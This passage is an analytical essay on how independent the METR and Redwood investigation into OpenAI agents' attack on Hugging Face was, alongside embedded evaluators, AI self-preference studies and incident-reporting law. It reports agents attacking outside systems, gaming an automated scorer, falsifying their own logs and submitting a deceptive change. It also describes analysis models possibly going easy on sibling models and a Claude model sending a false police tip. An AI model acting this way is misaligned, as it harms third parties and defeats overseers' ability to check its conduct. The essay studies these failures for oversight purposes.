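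To distinguish between these explanations, someone would have to ask OpenAI's staff what they knew on 27 June and what they would have lost by stopping the test. METR and Redwood could not pursue this because their agreement with OpenAI excluded its safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies. The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike checked key findings, but OpenAI had hired it to assist its lawyers. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the company's safety practices, but the public has only OpenAI's account of why its staff let the test continue.

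The agreed questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for a seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the misconduct. This was a fair question because many of the tasks were impossible, and an agent that can't succeed honestly is more likely to look for ways to cheat. Finding that the test had contributed could also shift some of the blame to its designers, though OpenAI had chosen to run it. The agreement left out three topics that METR had earlier proposed for such investigations: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents might have done something worse, and how training had produced the behaviour.

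The two teams disagreed in places. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that the agents had tried to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automated scorer into accepting them. OpenAI's shorter summary is closer to this view.

They also gave different impressions of whether the agents had tampered with the evidence. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering attempts it had observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, which record what each agent did and how it reasoned. The false entries they found were all small tests. Both statements could be true if they concern different logs, but someone who read only OpenAI's report wouldn't learn that some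 of the investigators' evidence contained false entries.

### How two days became six

OpenAI originally gave the outsiders two days. They started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and received about 200 more after asking for a wider set. In their first draft, they warned that they couldn't tell how complete this collection was.

On a second visit in early August, they found a way to check how much of the relevant activity the transcripts covered. They drew 100 random messages that agents had sent one another, picked out the 15 about the attack on Hugging Face, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had sent them. They found the senders of only three. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the collection held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The first two drafts therefore relied on a minority of the evidence, which OpenAI had chosen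 by searching for signs of the intrusion.

For the third visit, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts, using a simple search that the team could inspect. This time the team traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them and identified a likely author for six more. Because the sample was small, the true share of messages that could be traced or given a likely author could be as low as about 95%, but that is still far better than 30%.

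The fuller data also changed the findings. The team learned only on its third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their records. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, even outsiders with no interest in protecting OpenAI would have missed this.

The outsiders could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they depended on its willingness to keep adding data. After the first visit, OpenAI chose to proceed without a fuller set of transcripts because it would take too long to assemble, and the outsiders agreed as long as they could describe the gap. There is no sign that OpenAI chose the first transcripts to mislead anyone. Its staff were still working out what had happened, and they helped to show how much was missing.

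Outside reviewers at the hospital could run a similar check on the ward. They could draw 100 patients at random from the admissions desk's list and count how many appear in the file the ward gave them.

### What the outsiders needed from OpenAI

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it did accept free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 at the usual prices, to analyse the data. Unlike a fee, this was not money the investigators could keep. But they could not have finished in time without it, or without OpenAI's tenfold increase in the limit on how much text they could process per minute.

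OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private version quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. Their one safeguard was a statement at the front of the report on whether OpenAI had removed anything important without a note in the text, and they stated that it had not.

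Wijk and colleagues explained in a footnote that METR's work relies on good relationships with AI companies. They worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They acknowledged that this concern "impacted judgment calls we made" while drafting, editing and agreeing on redactions, but they stood by their conclusions.

This is an unusually frank disclosure, but readers can't tell from it which passages would have been harsher. The investigators may not know either, since people are bad at judging their own bias. METR might lose future invitations by being too critical, but it has a reason to be tough, because its reports would be of little use if people thought companies could soften them. METR has criticised Anthropic's risk reports despite needing access to Anthropic too.

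Whether the investigation counts as independent depends on the claim being checked. The outside investigators checked a nearly complete record of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but they weren't allowed to examine whether OpenAI ran its tests responsibly. One could object that an investigation isn't independent if the company under investigation sets the questions, supplies the evidence, can cut the text and decides whether to invite the same people again. Air accident investigators don't need an invitation, and they have a legal right to the evidence. The outside investigators would probably accept much of this objection, since they described all these limits themselves. They still thought the exercise set an excellent precedent, and it produced findings that OpenAI had not published.

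The outsiders could not have come to rely on the prototype, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had never released it. In that respect they were ideal reviewers, but they couldn't test it. OpenAI had locked it away and said that even its own researchers had no access. The other 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, and the outsiders depended on that model throughout their investigation.

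### When AI models read the evidence

Three people could not have read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Even if they averaged one million tokens, 1,300 of them would contain about a billion words, which would take one person more than 30 years to read full-time at 250 words a minute.

The team therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and used a related model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to sort messages. The agents searched for particular kinds of behaviour, rated what they found and wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators read some of the transcripts and messages themselves, but the material was often hard to interpret, and they largely had to trust the agents' work even though they described the agents as often unreliable.

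Some errors had nothing to do with leniency. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the team did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Estimates of how many agents were interested in tampering with their records also changed with the criteria. An AI classifier put the share at 20% at least, but the team thought the classifier had interpreted the question narrowly. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria, were around 50%.

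Other errors made the agents in the incident look better than they were. One had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent that wrote this up didn't make the deception clear. The team asked a second analysis agent to look again. It suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change and the project's owner might have done so too. Wijk and colleagues found no specific evidence that either analysis agent had played down the deception on purpose, but they couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had sometimes misled them.

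In another case, an agent had considered a method because it would look "less suspicious". An analysis agent argued that this meant less suspicious to software, not to a person. That may be right, and a charitable reading isn't always biased. The team also worried that the analysis agents exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the attack was, an error that would not make anyone's conduct look better.

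Experiments have found that AI models can be lenient towards their own work. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reported that models scored their own writing higher than other texts that people considered equally good. Models that were better at recognising their own writing favoured it more. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges also favour models that make similar mistakes to theirs, even after accounting for those models' accuracy.

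Some of this preference is justified. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues, 2025) used questions with checkable answers and found that strong models often preferred their own answers because those answers were right. When strong models were wrong, though, they were more likely than weaker ones to prefer their own answer. Reasoning at length before judging reduced this harmful bias. All three teams tested how older models judged the quality of answers, so their results don't show how a 2026 model would judge another agent's misconduct.

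Simpler explanations could account for the leniency in the Hugging Face investigation, so it would be premature to call it motivated reasoning. A transcript contains the agent's own justification for each step, and anyone who spends a long time reading it might start to see things the agent's way. Models from the same company may also have learned similar habits from similar training, so one would rate the other's behaviour as normal. A third possibility, and the closest to motivated reasoning, is that the model was protecting the agents it was reading about. The team took this seriously because GPT-5.6 Sol had cooperated with other agents in the attack.

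Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same transcripts to several readers:

- If an unrelated company's model is just as lenient as GPT-5.6 Sol, the agents' own justifications are probably persuading both.
- If only related models are lenient, shared habits are more likely.
- If a model becomes more lenient when the experimenters tell it that the agent was a copy of itself, the label matters as well as the behaviour.
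- If it becomes more lenient when they tell it that a harsh finding will lead the company to withdraw it, something like a stake in the outcome is affecting its judgement.

The last comparison resembles telling half of the nurses that their ward will switch products whatever the review finds. A positive result would give investigators reason not to rely on the model, whatever the cause. It wouldn't show that the model wants anything in the way a nurse does, since the model might be imitating how people write about such situations.

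### Why agreement between the two teams proves less than it seems

OpenAI also used AI systems to search its records, so both teams' findings partly depend on how well OpenAI's models read transcripts. Both teams concluded that the agents had mostly tried to fool the automated scorer and rarely tried to deceive people. Their agreement is less reassuring if their tools tend to overlook the same things.

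Suppose there were 100 deceptive acts, and two teams' AI tools each find 80 of them. If the tools miss acts independently, the second team's tools will find about 16 of the 20 acts the first team's missed, and about 4 will go undetected. If both teams' tools miss the same acts, 20 will go undetected.

Investigators can estimate how many acts remain hidden by comparing two lists, as biologists do when they estimate the number of fish in a lake:

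estimated total = number on list A × number on list B ÷ number on both lists

If the tools were independent, about 64 acts would be on both lists, and the estimate would be 80 × 80 ÷ 64 = 100, the correct total. If the tools had identical blind spots, all 80 acts would be on both lists, the estimate would be 80 × 80 ÷ 80 = 80, and the investigators would conclude that they had found everything.

A second model from a different company would probably make the comparison more informative, though models from different companies can miss the same things too. OpenAI might not want a competitor's service to read its confidential transcripts, but it could run a freely downloadable model on its own computers. Investigators could also plant known examples of deception in the transcripts and count how many each tool reports, as the hospital could with triage errors.

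OpenAI wrote that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also wrote that, for its review, it had made its monitors better at spotting the kinds of behaviour that occurred in the incident. If the current system includes the same improvements, catching this incident is an easy test and gives little evidence of how the system would do on a new kind of incident. METR and Redwood did not check the claim about the alert because OpenAI's safeguards were outside their scope.

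A hospital could repeat this mistake without noticing if it asked a chatbot to summarise the ward's triage logs and the chatbot was built on the same model as the triage software. Both might underrate confusion in elderly patients, so the summary could leave out the software's main fault even if the reviewers had no attachment to the software.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

Most AI incidents get no outside investigation on the scale of the Hugging Face one. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

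In one case, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam, so it probably did little harm. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic and the police could disagree about how serious the incident was even if they agreed on every fact, because the police had to deal with the tip and Anthropic did not.

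AI companies have begun to let outsiders work among their staff, which could help them find such incidents sooner. METR had already tested a step in this direction with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) credits the four companies with allowing more access to private information and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start small operations of their own without permission, but could not make them hard to shut down. At least one outside evaluator had therefore recognised the general danger before the Hugging Face attack.

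Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's. They can publish their assessments, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report. By contrast, Anthropic could have blocked METR's earlier review of the staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6. The following month, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These groups also publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

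Evaluators who already work inside a company don't have to wait for an invitation after an incident, and they can ask staff about a decision while people still remember it. They may also see near misses that the company would never have announced. But they might come to share the staff's assumptions, as the shuttle engineers came to accept damaged O-rings. METR now works inside both companies, which gives it some protection, because if one pushed it out for being too critical, it would still have the other. It would have less protection if both companies came to prefer gentler evaluators.

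In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that Faculty, the AI business of the large consulting firm Accenture, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside the company. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, though Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better.

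Accenture is also Anthropic's customer and business partner. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude and that tens of thousands of Accenture developers would get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The two companies also set up a business group to help clients use Claude. If a serious finding forced Anthropic to withdraw its models, Accenture would have to replace them for its developers and clients. It could probably do so, because other companies sell similar models, but it would lose money and time.

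Anthropic's case for choosing Accenture is that the company knows how businesses use AI in practice. The experience that makes Accenture useful comes from relying on the product, which is the same trade-off as with the nurse who knows about the "possible stroke" workaround. The Faculty staff doing the evaluation might not depend much on Claude in their own work, but their employer's business still would, so replacing individual evaluators would solve only part of the problem.

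### Does using the product affect independence?

In its published criteria, Anthropic wrote that independent evaluators "shouldn't hold equity in the company they're evaluating" and shouldn't be financially or operationally dependent on it. Operational dependence matters most here because it could include dependence that involves no money. For example, a nurse who can't run her shift without the triage software is operationally dependent on it in the ordinary sense.

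The criterion is harder to apply to a large firm. Accenture uses Claude widely, but the study of daily chatbot users showed that using a product is different from depending on it. Accenture's dependence is a matter of how much of its work would stop if Claude disappeared, and for how long. It would be slight if developers could switch to a rival tool within a week, but serious if Accenture had built hundreds of clients' systems around Claude.

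METR is a difficult case too, because it needed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts. That dependence ended with the investigation, and the prototype was the main subject, so the investigators had little reason to protect GPT-5.6 Sol for their own convenience. But they relied on it for information, which is a different problem, because any bias in the model could lead even a neutral investigator to a wrong answer.

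Anthropic is also in early discussions with Hugging Face about having it evaluate Anthropic's models. Hugging Face was the victim of the July attack and published its own technical account, so it knows first-hand what such an incident looks like. It may also be stricter than average about agents that leave their test environments. But the attackers were OpenAI's agents, so this experience gives Hugging Face no obvious reason to favour or punish Anthropic in particular.

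Anthropic noted in September that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluation groups, has a standard for outside assessments, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. Embedded evaluation goes further than most outside assessments because the evaluators stay for months and see a company's decisions as well as its models.

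### What the law requires

American state laws deal mainly with reporting incidents. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These deadlines make it harder for a company to conceal an incident, but it can still choose who investigates.

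Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026). An annual audit is a poor substitute for an incident review because the auditor may arrive months after the incident, when hindsight has had time to affect what staff remember. But the auditor could check whether the company had followed up its earlier warnings, which METR and Redwood could not do.

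In the European Union, the AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the authorities. Under a voluntary code of practice, those companies should also use independent outside evaluators in some circumstances. For high-risk uses of AI, which include triaging emergency patients, the Act requires the system's provider to investigate serious incidents and cooperate with the authorities. The company that sold the ward's software could therefore be the first to investigate it.

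At the federal level in the United States, AI companies have made voluntary commitments to outside review. Anthropic and others signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. In December, six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

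GovAI, a research institute that studies AI policy, has called for independent investigations to be mandatory. This would address the worry in Wijk and colleagues' footnote, because a company could not refuse to admit investigators over a critical report. But OpenAI's researchers, who spoke openly to people their employer had invited, might be more guarded with people it had to let in. The "safe space" for staff in England's hospital investigations is one way to reduce this problem.
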